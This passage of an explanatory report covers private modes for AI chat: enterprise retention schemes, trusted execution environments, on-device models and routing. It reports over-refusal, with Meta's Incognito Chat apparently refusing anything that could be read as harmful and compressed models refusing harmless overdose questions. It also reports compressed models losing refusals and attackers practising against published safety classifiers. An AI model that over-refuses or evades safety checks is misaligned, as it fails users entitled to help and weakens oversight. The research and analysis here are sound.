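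Businesses that use EFS get nearly the same service as those that don't. It doesn't change the model's behaviour, the API price or the usage limits, and Anthropic doesn't charge for it. Customers pay their cloud company to store and move the data. They also have to accept automated monitoring, so EFS doesn't meet the needs of an organisation that wants no analysis across requests at all.

Until EFS was ready, Anthropic offered eligible customers temporary zero data retention when they used Fable in internal business applications. Anthropic's rules and real-time safety classifiers still applied, and the company could withdraw the offer for misuse or other reasons.

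### Where the two schemes stand

*Anthropic Expands Enterprise Safeguards for Detecting AI Misuse* (Kovacs, 2026) reported that EFS entered public beta in late November. When the system detects a possible threat, it creates a "Safety Case" that the customer's security team can open. According to Pogorelec, these cases contain no prompts or responses, and staff at Anthropic and the cloud companies can't review the underlying conversations. No one uses the data to train models or classifiers.

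The beta covers Anthropic's developer platform (including the version on Amazon's cloud), Amazon Bedrock and Google Cloud. Support for Microsoft Foundry is still to come. On Bedrock and Google's managed service, the cloud company runs the safeguards and the data stays in that company's environment. Organisations outside EFS and the temporary arrangement must still accept 30-day retention to use Covered Models.

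OpenAI began phasing in PSP for API customers on 22 September, according to Convective. By November, OpenAI's developer documentation listed zero data retention with PSP as an option for customers who set up their own storage. It also cited the technical white paper OpenAI had promised in August.

Under that documentation, OpenAI may make particular models ineligible for zero retention for particular customers, after telling them in writing. It can then keep their content in encrypted logs on its own infrastructure, without human review unless the law requires it. If OpenAI considers it reasonably necessary to investigate or prevent severe risks, it can instead keep content that its classifiers flag and have people review it. OpenAI can therefore make retention a condition of using a model for specific customers, while Anthropic made it the default for everyone.

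These developments help settle whether safety justified Anthropic's June rule. Anthropic named a serious harm and gave a plausible reason why checking single requests would miss it, but it did not publish how many attacks it found only because it had kept the data. A justified restriction must also be the least restrictive one that works. If EFS detects misuse about as well, Anthropic can no longer justify requiring customers who could use EFS to have their data stored on Anthropic's servers. The temporary offer of zero retention weakens the case further, since Anthropic was willing to go without some customers' data for several months. Anthropic could reply that it chose organisations it trusted and limited them to internal uses, which is a fair reason to treat them differently from strangers.

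### What remains undisclosed

Neither company's announcement includes a detection rate or a false-alarm rate for its scheme. Without these rates, a customer can't tell whether PSP or EFS catches as much misuse as 30 days of storage with the provider, or how many harmless projects will trigger an alert. It is also unclear from the announcements how well either system can connect activity across customers. An attacker using stolen credentials from three companies might leave a third of the evidence in each company's storage.

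It is also unclear what Anthropic does when a customer ignores a Safety Case. Sending alerts to the customer works well if the culprit is a rogue employee or someone who has stolen a password, but badly if the organisation itself is responsible. OpenAI receives at least the category and severity of an alert and can use them to decide whether to act. Anthropic can still enforce its rules, but its announcement doesn't explain how much its staff learn from an EFS alert.

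Outsiders have no simple way to confirm that staff can't read the content. Sanchit Vir Gogia, an analyst at Greyhound Research, told CBINEWS (*OpenAI新增AI安全层，在不保留企业数据的前提下检测滥用*, 2026) that OpenAI's design is entirely feasible but hard to verify. He also said that zero data retention moves the work of investigating incidents to the customer. A large bank has a team for this, but a small clinic that builds an appointment assistant probably doesn't.

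Hardware that can prove which software it is running may help with verification. But Tetali's conference abstract, *Improving Safety with Privacy*, lists appeals, incidents and software updates among the challenges that remain even with such technology. Tetali leads OpenAI's work on privacy-preserving infrastructure, and so has a professional interest in making it succeed.

### Businesses have a choice that consumers lack

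Neither scheme covers people with personal accounts. PSP is for eligible API and enterprise customers, and zero data retention never applied to ChatGPT's Free, Plus, Go or Pro plans, as The Next Web's *OpenAI previews Private Safety Processing to keep zero data retention* explained. Anthropic was already storing conversations from its consumer plans, so its 30-day rule made no difference to them. After the September announcement, PYMNTS's *Anthropic Revises Enterprise Data Retention Policy After Customer Pushback* reported that the June policy would continue for non-enterprise subscribers.

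A bank can therefore keep its conversations with Fable away from Anthropic's staff, but someone asking the model about kidney disease from a personal account can't.

Some of this difference has practical reasons. Most people don't have cloud storage with their own encryption keys, and a provider can't rely on a person to investigate their own misuse. If the only evidence were on the user's computer, a fraudster would delete it. Businesses also sign contracts and have a reputation to lose, while anyone can open a free account in minutes.

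But none of these reasons requires the provider's staff to have routine access. A provider could keep encrypted copies of consumer chats for a short time and let only automated systems analyse them, with human review limited to serious alerts. OpenAI already offers something similar to businesses whose encrypted content it stores. Consumers would still have to trust the provider's controls, but they would have more privacy than they have now and lose little protection. Until a provider explains why this can't work for consumers, the difference between what businesses and consumers are offered looks avoidable.

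The business schemes, like temporary chats on business accounts, may hide an employee's question about depression from the provider's staff but not from the employer, whose cloud storage may hold the exchange for a month. The company behind an app can hold its users' questions in the same way. Employers and app companies should both limit access to the few staff who investigate alerts.

### Choices for the designer

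The designer should start with a narrow scope. OpenAI's safety summaries currently cover suicide, self-harm and harm to others, though the company may extend the method to areas such as biology and cybersecurity. With each new category, the provider keeps notes about more people, most of whom will have done nothing wrong. It should add a category only if that category passes the test for differences justified by safety, which tax evasion and rude messages wouldn't. Passing the test here means showing that checks on single conversations miss the harm.

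How long a provider keeps warning signs should depend on how quickly they accumulate. Suppose the five signs in the earlier example appear a week apart. A 30-day window can hold all five, so the estimate reaches 20%. A two-week window never holds more than two, so the estimate peaks at 0.9%, and with a three-day window it peaks at 0.3%. Keeping the data for two months would help only if the signs came further apart. A provider can run this comparison on its own test cases and choose the shortest period that lets it detect nearly as much as a longer one would. It can also delete the conversation sooner than the note.

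The choice of reviewer depends partly on what happens after an alert. If the assistant only adds a helpline number or asks a gentle question, no person needs to read anything, because a false alarm does little harm. But if the service suspended everyone with a 20% chance of being an attacker, it would punish four innocent people for each guilty one. A trained reviewer can catch many of these mistakes, but has to read private text to do so. The provider should therefore reserve human review for alerts that could have serious consequences, show the reviewer only the relevant exchanges and log every access. Businesses can have their own staff do this work.

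People also need a way to appeal, but a user whose account is suspended because of a score has no evidence to cite if the underlying conversations are gone. The provider could keep encrypted copies of the flagged exchanges until the appeal period ends and let the user decide whether a reviewer may open them. Individuals could then share content to correct a mistake, as businesses can under PSP. For notes about a user's own safety, a simpler remedy is to let the user see them and delete any that are wrong. The app should lock these notes separately, as it would a health profile.

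Finally, the provider has to tell people about the monitoring before they turn memory off or open a temporary chat. For a service that follows these choices, the notice might read: "Turning off memory won't turn off safety notes. If a chat suggests that you or someone else could be in serious danger, we may keep a short note for 30 days. We use it only to respond more safely. You can see notes about your own safety in Settings and turn them off there." The provider should also publish the categories it monitors for misuse, how long it keeps the data and who can read it. It can keep the exact warning signs secret, since publishing them would mainly help people trying to avoid detection.

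## Processing requests on servers the provider cannot read

In most private modes the provider can still read a conversation while the model answers it. Encryption protects the message on its way to the data centre, but an ordinary server has to decrypt the text before a model can use it, and whoever controls the server could copy it. A trusted execution environment (TEE) is meant to prevent this. It is an area of a server that the processor isolates from the rest of the machine, its operating system and the staff who run it. The processor encrypts the area's memory with keys that the staff never have. Someone can then ask a model far too large for a phone about their kidney disease without the provider seeing the question.

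### One request, step by step

Suppose someone asks the ibuprofen question through Private Processing, Meta's system for running AI features in WhatsApp. Meta describes a process that goes roughly like this:

1. The phone obtains an anonymous credential, which proves that the request comes from a genuine copy of WhatsApp without revealing whose.
2. The phone connects through a relay that another company runs. The relay hides the phone's internet address from Meta and can't read the message.
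3. The server's hardware sends an attestation, a signed statement containing a cryptographic fingerprint of the software it has loaded. Changing the software changes the fingerprint. The phone checks the signature and looks for the fingerprint in a log that a third party keeps. If the check fails, the phone sends nothing.
4. The phone encrypts the question with a temporary key that only it and the TEE share.
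5. Inside the TEE, the software decrypts the question, the model writes an answer, and the software encrypts the answer for the phone.
6. When the session ends, the system loses access to the messages. It never writes them to a disk.

The relay and the anonymous credential also protect against a dishonest employee. An employee who had secretly broken into one server still couldn't direct a particular person's questions to it, because Meta doesn't know who sent each request.

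### What people still have to trust

Attestation shows that genuine hardware is running a particular piece of software, but somebody still has to inspect that software to check that it is harmless. Apple publishes the programs that run on its servers, and Meta has promised researchers access to its own. The public log also limits what a court or government can do secretly, because a provider ordered to start copying chats would have to release changed software, and outsiders could notice its new fingerprint in the log.

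Outside verification works only if the log is in order. TechRepublic's *Meta AI Incognito Chat* (2026) reports that in May the security firm Secorizon checked 40 sections of the log for Meta's Private Processing, which Cloudflare hosts. Thirty were still in their initial state and ten had never been set up. This casts doubt on whether outsiders could verify that Meta couldn't read anyone's chats, though it doesn't show that Meta could.

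People also have to trust the chip maker, whose keys make the attestation believable. InfoQ (2025) quotes a commenter who pointed out that a manufacturer could share access willingly or under compulsion. To address this, Apple requires at least two independent vendors to vouch for any component that could leak data. An attacker who compromised only Intel, NVIDIA or Google would not break the chain of trust (InfoQ, 2026).

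Auditors can find faults that neither attestation nor a published program reveals alone. The security company NCC Group reviewed the architecture of Google's system, one of its encryption libraries and its relay. According to the news aggregator Particle News, NCC Group found that timing could leak information through the relay, and that flaws in the attestation code could let someone disrupt the service. An audit covers only the parts reviewed, as they were at the time, so the provider needs a new one after major changes.

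Even a well-audited TEE can fail. Meta acknowledges that researchers have repeatedly bypassed TEE protections and that people with physical access to a server might defeat them. It also acknowledges that error logs could accidentally contain messages, so it allows only approved kinds of log entries to leave the TEE. A TEE doesn't protect the phone, where a partner who knows the password can read an open chat or take a screenshot.

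### Three systems and the models behind them

Apple introduced Private Cloud Compute in 2024 for requests too complex for its devices, and at first ran it only on its own chips in its own data centres. In June 2026, Apple announced in *Expanding Private Cloud Compute* that it would also use NVIDIA chips in Google's data centres, while keeping control of the software. Only the largest of Apple's new language models, AFM 3 Cloud Pro, runs there, according to iDrop News' *Siri Isn't Gemini*. The model handles complex reasoning and tasks that require the assistant to use other tools.

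Private Cloud Compute is Apple's default, so users who want privacy get the same models as everyone else, but this doesn't make Siri as capable as Google's own assistant. Apple built its models with technology from Google's Gemini, but its software chief, Craig Federighi, said Apple uses none of the Gemini models that Google deploys (MacDailyNews' *New Apple Foundation Models contain 'none' of Google's Gemini Assistant* (2026)).

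In July Apple added a pop-up that asks for permission before a feature sends data to Google Cloud (Christoffel, 2026, *Apple adds new popup for AI features that send data to Google*). People who refuse presumably lose the features that depend on AFM 3 Cloud Pro. Apple could reduce the loss by sending their requests to the smaller model in its own data centres. It should also confirm that the Google servers now have every protection it promised, since in June it planned to phase these in over the summer.

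Google's Private AI Compute has a much narrower use. *Private AI Compute* (Yagnik, 2025) introduced it as a way to run Google's "most capable" Gemini models in a sealed environment on Google's own chips. Its first uses were Magic Cue, which suggests relevant information on Pixel phones, and summaries in the Recorder app. Google's *Android's Agentic Future* (May 2026) again connects the system with proactive features such as Magic Cue, and says that many other Gemini features use Google's general infrastructure.

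Ordinary Gemini chats can't have the same protection, because Google keeps copies and its reviewers read some of them. A user who wants to ask Gemini about ibuprofen therefore can't choose a server that Google can't read. Google already runs large Gemini models in trusted execution environments (TEEs), so it could probably offer that choice, although serving every chat this way would need much more capacity.

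Meta first planned to use Private Processing to summarise unread messages and suggest replies. Private Processing now also runs Incognito Chat, a private conversation with Meta AI. Meta planned a related feature, Side Chat, to answer questions about a WhatsApp conversation without interrupting it. *Whatsapp Introduces New Side Chat with Meta AI* (Mallick, 2026) reported the feature's introduction in June.

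| System | Main uses | Same model as default users? |
|---|---|---|
| Apple's Private Cloud Compute | Siri and other Apple features that need a server | Yes, because the private system is the default |
| Google's Private AI Compute | Magic Cue and Recorder summaries | Google names no model version, and Gemini chats run elsewhere |
| Meta's Private Processing | WhatsApp writing help, Incognito Chat and Side Chat | Meta hasn't said |

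### Meta's Incognito Chat

Meta launched Incognito Chat in WhatsApp and the Meta AI app on 13 May 2026. It doesn't save conversations, and it can search the web without linking the search to the user. At launch it accepted only text. In mid-August Meta's launch page still described the feature as rolling out over the coming months, so some people may have had to wait for it.

Closing the app or locking the phone ends the session and erases its context. If a user mentions kidney disease, then puts the phone down to find the ibuprofen packet and it locks, the assistant will no longer have that information when they return. Meta could avoid this by letting the phone keep the conversation for a few minutes and resend it when the user unlocks the phone. A user who wants a longer record could also store one on the phone without giving Meta a copy.

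The person also couldn't send a photograph of the packet when the feature launched. TEEs can handle images, as Apple's private photo-editing service shows, so this limit is avoidable, though images raise a separate safety problem.

It is unclear whether Incognito Chat refuses more questions than ordinary Meta AI. Will Cathcart, the head of WhatsApp, told reporters that it would refuse questions that someone could interpret as harmful or illegal and steer the conversation elsewhere (MacRumors' *Meta AI App Gets 'Incognito Chat' as OpenAI Faces Lawsuits* (2026)). "Could interpret" suggests a broad rule, but ordinary Meta AI also has guardrails, and Cathcart's reported remarks don't compare the two. Meta's launch announcement, *Introducing a Completely Private Way to Chat With AI*, doesn't mention refusals.

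A provider that normally catches cyberattacks by looking across conversations might have reason to refuse some borderline requests for attack code in a mode where it can't do that. The same reason doesn't apply to the question about sleeping pills, which the assistant can answer carefully without a history. Ending the session after a refusal would be especially harmful, because someone in a crisis would have to explain everything again to an assistant that had just turned them away.

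Meta could also be clearer about training. TechRepublic noted that Meta's launch announcement doesn't include a separate training policy for these conversations. If the system works as Meta describes, the company has no text to train on, so it should be easy for Meta to say it won't train on them.

### Who answers for a bad answer

When a provider cannot read conversations with its AI, it can be difficult to hold anyone responsible for bad advice. *WhatsApp's Incognito Chat Makes Meta AI Conversations Private* (Jungco, 2026) cites the cybersecurity expert Alan Woodward, who thinks people's questions to an AI should stay private but told the BBC he worries about a lack of accountability for what it tells them.

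Suppose Incognito Chat tells the person with kidney disease that two weeks of ibuprofen is fine, and they end up in hospital. The conversation disappeared when the phone locked. The patient can't prove what the assistant wrote, Meta can't look it up, and a court can't order Meta to produce a record that doesn't exist. Meta also has no records that could show whether a new version of the model is giving the same advice to thousands of other people.

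One option is to let users keep the record. Meta has promised an in-app log of the requests a person sends to Private Processing, the data they share and the details of the secure connection. Pixel owners can already log when their phones call Private AI Compute, though they first have to turn on the developer options, according to 9to5Google. A log of connections won't settle a dispute about medical advice unless it includes the answer. And if the phone stores the answer as ordinary text, the provider can argue that the user edited it.

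A signed transcript would let an investigator confirm that the provider's software had produced a particular answer. After answering, the trusted execution environment (TEE) would compute a fingerprint of the question, the answer, the model version and the provider's instructions, and sign it with a key verified by attestation. Only the patient's phone would store the text and the signature. If the patient later complained, the investigator could recompute the fingerprint and check it against the signature. The provider could then ask the same version the same question many times to learn how often it makes the mistake.

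The signature also creates a risk for the user, because anyone who gets the signed transcript can prove that the conversation took place, and someone living with a violent partner may need to deny it. The app should therefore ask before saving a signed copy, and lock it as it would a health profile. A good time to ask is right after the assistant gives advice about a medicine, because most people won't think to keep evidence until something has gone wrong, and by then the session is gone.

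Testing before release protects people who never save anything. The provider can put thousands of invented medical questions to the model without reading any real chats. A TEE makes these tests more useful because attestation can show that the public is using the version the testers approved, as long as the fingerprint covers the model and its instructions as well as the surrounding code. But real people ask things that testers don't think of, so the provider still needs a button for reporting a bad answer, which sends only the exchange the user selects.

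With these measures, Woodward's objection is a reason to build a private mode carefully, but not a good reason to keep everyone's conversations. Most people will never need theirs as evidence, and a leak could harm any of them.

### The cost in speed and money

Measurements from 2025 and 2026 suggest that TEEs needn't make large models much slower or more expensive. In *Confidential LLM Inference*, Chrapek, Copik and colleagues (2025) found that NVIDIA's H100, a widely used AI chip, processed 4% to 8% fewer tokens per second in confidential mode. The loss shrank as the chip handled longer inputs and more requests at once. *EnclaveX* (2026) found the same pattern on the newer H200.

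Wang, Waqas and Smith (2026) report a less favourable result in *Benchmarking Confidential GPU Inference on NVIDIA H100 under Intel TDX*. They ran two models on a rented server with a single H100, at a fixed rate of requests. Confidential mode cut throughput by 15% for the smaller model and 17.5% for the larger one, and the first token took 22% and 28% longer to arrive, respectively.

The delay can become much longer when a server is nearly full. With 32 simultaneous requests to the larger model, the median wait for the first token was 2.9 seconds in normal mode and 20.8 seconds in confidential mode, because the confidential server had already reached its limit. Wang and colleagues suggest starting with 15% to 25% spare capacity. A provider that gives its private mode too few servers could make it very slow, even though the protection itself adds little delay.

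Asad and Grunseid (2026) measured how much confidential mode slows the newer B200 and traced the slowdown to its causes in *Benchmarking Confidential Computing Performance on NVIDIA Blackwell GPUs*. Confidential mode reduced throughput by about 1% to 3% with well-configured software, but by 34% to 39% with one standard program running a small model. Both work for Confidential.ai, so they have an interest in reporting small losses, but they tested with the mode on and off on the same machine and published the poor results too.

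Most of the avoidable slowdown comes from communication between the main processor and the graphics chip (GPU) that runs the model. Confidential mode adds about 12 millionths of a second to each command the processor sends. In one test, each step of generating text took about 185 commands, which added 2.3 milliseconds to a step that normally took 4.5. Bundling the commands removes nearly all of this delay. When a model runs on several GPUs, they also have to encrypt what they send each other. Bundling doesn't reduce that delay, but using no more GPUs than the model needs does. One large model slowed by about 3% on eight GPUs and 1.5% on four.

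If a confidential server costs the same per hour as an ordinary one, its lower throughput raises the cost per token.

| Chip and study | Loss of throughput | Extra computing cost per token |
|---|---|---|
| H100, Chrapek and colleagues | 4% to 8% | 4% to 9% |
| H100, Wang and colleagues | 15% to 17.5% | 18% to 21% |
| B200, well configured, Asad and Grunseid | 1% to 3% | 1% to 3% |
| B200, standard software, Asad and Grunseid | 34% to 39% | 52% to 64% |

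For a subscriber whose answers cost $5 a month to compute, private processing would add at most about 15 cents on the well-configured B200, or about a dollar based on the more expensive H100 result. Engineers, audits and any surcharge from the cloud company would cost extra. These sums are too small to explain a weaker model in private mode, so that difference is probably avoidable.

### Computing on encrypted data

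Homomorphic encryption offers a stronger guarantee in principle, because users don't have to trust the chip maker to keep their questions secret. The phone encrypts the question, the server calculates on the encrypted text without decrypting it, and only the phone can decrypt the answer.

Computing on encrypted data is slow. Chrapek and colleagues estimate that it can take up to 10,000 times as much time and space as ordinary computing. At that rate, an answer that normally takes ten seconds would take about 28 hours. The figure is a general upper limit, and they did not measure it on a language model. But they found that even simple image recognition took minutes, and they judged the method impractical for language models. The method also doesn't prove that the server ran the right model, which attestation can do. A TEE is therefore the practical choice for a chatbot in 2026.

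### Safety checks inside the protected area

A trusted execution environment (TEE) hides text from the provider's staff, but the software inside can still read it. A private mode can therefore keep any check that needs only the current conversation, but checks that rely on the user's history, the user's identity or a human reader are much harder to keep.

| Safety check | Can it run in a TEE that keeps nothing? |
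|---|---|
| Refusing a dangerous request | Yes |
| Scanning the current chat and showing a helpline | Yes |
| Asking about health, or using a profile the user attaches | Yes |
| Noticing signs of self-harm across several chats | Only if the user's phone keeps a note |
| Connecting an attacker's requests across chats or accounts | No |
| Having a person review an alert | Only if the user sends the exchange |
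| Suspending someone who keeps breaking the rules | No, if the system can't identify them |

The phone can make up for some of the missing history. When a classifier in the TEE detects a sign of despair, it could send a short encrypted note back with the answer, and the phone could attach that note to the next conversation. This would work for many people who want protection and agree to it, but an attacker would delete the note. The Decoder's *Meta AI gets a private mode where no conversation data is stored* notes that Mark Zuckerberg, Meta's chief executive, didn't address how the company would detect misuse in Incognito Chat.

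A provider could instead store encrypted notes on its own servers and let only approved software in a TEE read them. The software could then look for patterns over several weeks without showing the text to staff. But this loses one of the main benefits of erasing everything, because anyone who later broke into the system might obtain old notes as well as current messages. The provider would also have to link each person's requests, which Meta's anonymous credentials prevent. Like other safety notes, these notes would need their own data permission.

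Publishing the software can also make the classifiers easier to evade, because attackers who can download a classifier can practise against it until they find wording that gets through. The provider could keep the classifier's parameters secret and publish only their fingerprint, along with the code that controls what may leave the TEE. Outsiders could then confirm that an alert can't send a conversation to the provider, even if they don't know exactly what triggers an alert.

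Images are the hardest case because US law requires providers to report apparent child sexual abuse material. A classifier inside a TEE could block such an image, but reporting it would require sending the image or information about it outside the TEE. A provider that adds images to a mode like Incognito Chat would have to either block them without reporting, if the law allows that, or build a narrow exception like the one in OpenAI's zero data retention. It would have to explain any such exception before the user attaches an image.

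## Processing requests on the user's own device

A trusted execution environment (TEE) still requires people to trust the chip maker, the auditors and the software on a distant server. Running the model on the person's own device avoids the server but means using a much smaller model. The smaller model's answers are nearly as good for some tasks and much worse for others.

### Why a phone needs a smaller model

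A model's parameters normally have to be in the device's working memory while the model generates an answer. Developers often store each parameter in 16 bits, or 2 bytes, so 3 billion parameters take 6 gigabytes (GB). An iPhone 16 Pro has 8 GB, which the model has to share with the operating system and open apps. Quantisation makes the model fit by storing each parameter in fewer bits.

| Parameters | 16 bits each | 4 bits each | 2 bits each |
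|---|---|---|---|
| 3 billion | 6 GB | 1.5 GB | 0.75 GB |
| 20 billion | 40 GB | 10 GB | 5 GB |
| 235 billion | 470 GB | 118 GB | 59 GB |

The model also needs memory to keep track of the conversation. *Apple Intelligence Foundation Language Models* (2025) describes how Apple cut this memory by 37.5% by having the later layers of its phone model reuse results from the earlier ones.

The need for speed also limits a model's size, because the processor has to read the active parameters from memory for every token it generates. The iPhone 16 Pro can read about 60 GB a second, so a 1.5 GB model can generate at most about 40 tokens a second. A 10 GB model could generate at most about six, even if it fitted in memory.

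Quantisation rounds each parameter to the nearest available value. Sixteen bits can represent 65,536 values, 4 bits only 16, and 2 bits only four. The model can learn to compensate if developers simulate the rounding during training, as Apple did for its 3-billion-parameter model. Apple's 2025 tech report describes this as 2-bit training, but according to *AI Hardware Accelerators for Large Language Models* (2026), the parameters share a small set of values and the scheme is not uniformly 2-bit.

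*Intelligence per Watt* (Saad-Falcon, Narayan and colleagues, 2025) measured how rounding affects the accuracy of eight open models. Accuracy on reasoning and knowledge questions fell by about 2.5 percentage points from 16 bits to 8, and by about as much again from 8 to 4. On graduate-level questions, a 14-billion-parameter model at 4 bits scored 49.0%, slightly above the 48.5% scored by a 4-billion-parameter model from the same family at 16 bits. The larger model also takes less memory at those settings (7 GB against 8 GB), so it is usually better for a provider to compress a bigger model than to ship a small one at full precision.

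Developers can also get more from a small model through distillation, which means training it on the outputs of a large model so that it learns to imitate good answers as well as ordinary text. Apple distilled its current models from Google's Gemini models, according to *Large-Model AI for Apple Devices*. Distillation can pass on a way of summarising or reasoning, but a small model still has fewer parameters in which to store facts.

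Apple has partly got around the memory limit. Its stronger phone model, AFM 3 Core Advanced, has 20 billion parameters but uses only 1 to 4 billion at a time. The phone keeps the full model in flash storage, alongside photos and apps, and loads the parts that suit the request into memory. Flash is too slow to swap parts for every token, so Apple designed the model to select them once per prompt and change them only occasionally.

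### How much worse the answers are

*Intelligence per Watt* has the broadest comparison of local and cloud models, with more than a million single questions. The best local model, GPT-OSS-120B, answered 71% of them correctly, but it needs something like a laptop with 128 GB of memory. The paper's headline figure of 88.7% is higher because it counts a question as answered if any of more than 20 local models got it right, and people don't have that many models on their phones.

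| Type of question | GPT-OSS-120B, on a powerful laptop | Best cloud model, October 2025 |
|---|---|---|
| Everyday chat | 89% | 90% |
| Broad knowledge | 80% | 87% |
| General reasoning | 65% | 83% |
| Graduate-level subjects | 52% | 67% |

The everyday chat score is the weakest evidence of safety. It measures how often an automatic judge rated an answer at least as good as one from a large open model, and a fluent answer that omits a warning about kidneys could still receive that rating.

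Models running on phones did much worse. On an iPhone 16 Pro, Qwen3-4B, quantized to 4 bits, answered 38% of a mixed set of questions correctly and took 37 seconds per question. Gemma 3, another model of the same size, got 32% right.

All these models are at least a year old, and local models have improved quickly. The research group Epoch AI estimates that a single gaming graphics card can run models as capable as the best ones from 6 to 12 months earlier, though it warns that the real lag may be longer because developers tune small models for benchmarks. Phones have less memory than such a card, so the models they can run presumably lag further behind.

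Apple's own graders preferred the 2026 version of its 3-billion-parameter phone model on 46% of prompts and the 2025 version on 23%. They preferred the new version of its main server model by a wider margin, 65% to 9%, so the gap between Apple's phone and server models may have grown. Google's newest phone model, Gemini Nano 4, is up to four times faster than the previous version and uses up to 60% less battery, according to the Android Developers Blog (2026). None of these results compare phone models with the best cloud models.

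The gap between small models and the best systems is widest in long, multi-step tasks. *Blind Spots* (Suvarna, Desai and Elgohary, 2026) reports that on a test of command-line work, such as repairing software or configuring a server, the best systems complete 87.4% of tasks and the best small models complete 28.8%.

On narrow tasks, small models that run on the device can match or beat large ones. *Mobile AI Factory* (2026) describes a system that trains a small model for one task and one type of phone. Its models beat both Claude Sonnet 5 and DeepSeek V4 Flash on five of ten tasks and matched them on three more, though those two had only five examples to work from. *Beyond Scaling* (2026), a position paper in favour of local models, argues that small models are already good enough for scheduling, summaries and operating other apps. It acknowledges a substantial gap between small and large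 models in scientific reasoning, loosely specified programming and anything that needs deep knowledge of the world.

The ibuprofen question involves both kinds of task. Finding "chronic kidney disease" in a clinic letter is a narrow task that a phone model can probably do well. Working out how ibuprofen interacts with the disease and three other medicines takes knowledge that a small model may lack. Still, a small model with access to the letter could give safer advice than a large one without it.

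The letter also has to fit within the amount of text the model can handle at once. For Apple's smaller phone model, that is about 4,000 tokens, or roughly 3,000 words, including the instructions and the answer. If an app shortens a long hospital record to fit, it may cut the line about kidneys, so it should search the record for relevant passages first.

### What compression does to safety

Compressing a model can make it less safe even when its answers stay good, so it is a mistake for a provider to release a compressed model after testing safety only at full size. *Quality Is Not a Safety Proxy Under Quantization* (Kadadekar, 2026) compared six models, none larger than about 7 billion parameters, in up to nine compressed or uncompressed versions each. In nine of the compressed versions, quality held steady or improved while refusals of harmful requests fell by 12 to 68 percentage points.

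| Model and compression method | Change in a quality score | Change in refusals of harmful requests |
|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.2 1B, GPTQ | +8.5 points | −68.2 points |
| Phi-2, GPTQ | +3.2 points | −55.5 points |
| Llama 3.2 3B, AWQ | −0.8 points | −22.7 points |
| Mistral 7B, GPTQ | −0.3 points | −12.3 points |

GPTQ and AWQ are popular ways to compress a model to 4 bits. But a different 4-bit method changed refusals by less than 3 points in all six models, according to the automatic judge. One of the six still failed Kadadekar's wider safety check. The choice of method therefore mattered at least as much as the number of bits. Kadadekar worked alone, used automatic judges and tested only single requests in English, so the exact figures may not carry over to a commercial phone model. Providers still have to test the compressed version that people will use.

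Compression seems to weaken safety more in small models. *The Privacy and Security Risks of Edge LLM Optimization* (2026) found a much greater loss of safety in models with fewer than 4 billion parameters than in models with 7 to 8 billion. Models that run on phones are usually in the smaller group. In one example, a model with 1.5 billion parameters refused a harmful request at 16-bit precision but answered it in full at 4-bit, without any attempt to trick it.

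*Silent Alarm* (2026) notes that compression can also sometimes make a model refuse more. A model that refuses too much might not tell a parent what to do about an overdose. Providers should therefore test compressed models on harmless questions that sound dangerous as well as on harmful ones.

*Q-realign* (2026) restores, during quantisation, some of the safe behaviour that models lost in further training. Harmful answers fell to 7.6% on average, the lowest rate of any method tested. At 8 bits, the models stayed about as accurate as with other methods, but models for phones often need to use fewer bits.

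Most people are more likely to be harmed by a wrong answer than by a model answering a request it should have refused. On the broad knowledge test in *Intelligence per Watt*, a local model with 8 billion parameters got 27% of questions wrong, while the best cloud model got 13% wrong. Someone who relied on the local model would get about twice as many false answers, probably in the same confident tone.

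### Life without a server

When a provider discovers that its model gives dangerous advice about a medicine, it can fix a cloud service for everyone within hours. A phone that runs the model itself keeps using the old version until its owner installs an update, which may take months. As with Incognito Chat, the provider may not even discover the problem.

The provider can fix much of this by putting a small safety classifier on the phone, together with a list of crisis lines and reviewed answers to the most dangerous common questions, and updating them separately from the model. These files are small enough to download overnight, and fetching them reveals nothing about what the person has asked. Apple already uses separate guardrail models for different languages. The classifier takes up memory, though, and attackers can study it.

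When a phone processes requests itself, the provider can't look for misuse across many users, but this matters less than it would in the cloud. An attacker who wants to avoid monitoring would choose an open-weight model, which anyone can download, over the phone's built-in assistant. Epoch AI found that since January 2026 the best open-weight models have been only about four months behind the best closed ones. The phone's model should still refuse dangerous requests, but the lack of monitoring is a weak reason to withhold it from everyone else.

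Processing requests on the device means the provider has no central store of conversations for a court order to reach, and a thief would have to break into phones one at a time. A careless backup can remove this protection. Apple's new Siri app, for example, syncs conversation history between a person's devices through iCloud. Apple describes the syncing as private, but someone who chose on-device inference to keep their questions on one phone should be able to turn syncing off without losing the history on that phone.

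### Sending only the hard requests away

A router is software that decides whether a local or remote model should answer a request. Saad-Falcon and colleagues simulated one for 80 million requests, with four local models on a powerful Apple computer. The local models could handle 81% of the requests, and a router that chose correctly 80% of the time cut energy use by 64% compared with sending everything to a large model.

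Answer quality held up in the simulation because every misrouted request went to the large model. That rule is sensible for saving energy but bad for privacy. Of every 100 requests, 19 needed the large model, but the router would have sent about 35, so about 16 would have shared users' data unnecessarily. A phone would have to send more because its model is weaker.

In a private mode, the router needs to consider the content of a request as well as its difficulty.

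| What the request contains | If the local model is good at this task | If it isn't |
|---|---|---|
| Nothing personal | Answer on the phone | Offer an ordinary server |
| Personal details that don't affect the answer | Answer on the phone | Remove them, then offer to send the rest |
| Personal details that the answer depends on | Answer on the phone | Offer a server with a TEE, or give a limited answer |

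If someone has refused to have requests processed off the device, that refusal still applies to difficult questions, so the app has to ask before it sends anything.

Small models are bad at predicting whether they will succeed at a task, so asking the local model is an unreliable way to judge difficulty. Suvarna and colleagues found that two models with 9 billion parameters overestimated their success rates by 22 to 41 percentage points, compared with 13 to 15 for a much larger model. One of them estimated an 88% chance of success on a task that it then failed in all 32 attempts. Letting the model try repeatedly doesn't solve the problem either. With 32 attempts at each task, the better of the two small models found a correct solution for 84% of tasks instead of 55%, but both were poor at recognising which attempt had worked.

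A more reliable router uses failure rates measured before release. The provider tests how often the local model fails on each kind of request, such as summarising an email or checking a drug interaction. On the phone, a small classifier only has to identify the kind of request, and the router looks up the failure rate for that kind.

### Removing personal details before sending

Suppose the phone's model can't answer the ibuprofen question well, and the person agrees to send it to an ordinary server without identifying details. They have written:

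"I'm Anna Reid, 58. Dr Patel at the Northside clinic says I have stage 3 chronic kidney disease, and I take ramipril. Can I take ibuprofen every day for two weeks for a sore knee?"

| Detail | What happens to the answer without it | What the phone should send |
|---|---|---|
| Anna Reid, Dr Patel, Northside clinic | Nothing | Nothing |
| 58 | Very little, if an age range replaces it | "In their fifties" |
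| Chronic kidney disease | It becomes ordinary advice, which could put Anna in hospital | The name of the disease |
| Ramipril | It loses a second warning, because ibuprofen and this blood pressure drug can harm the kidneys together | The name of the drug |

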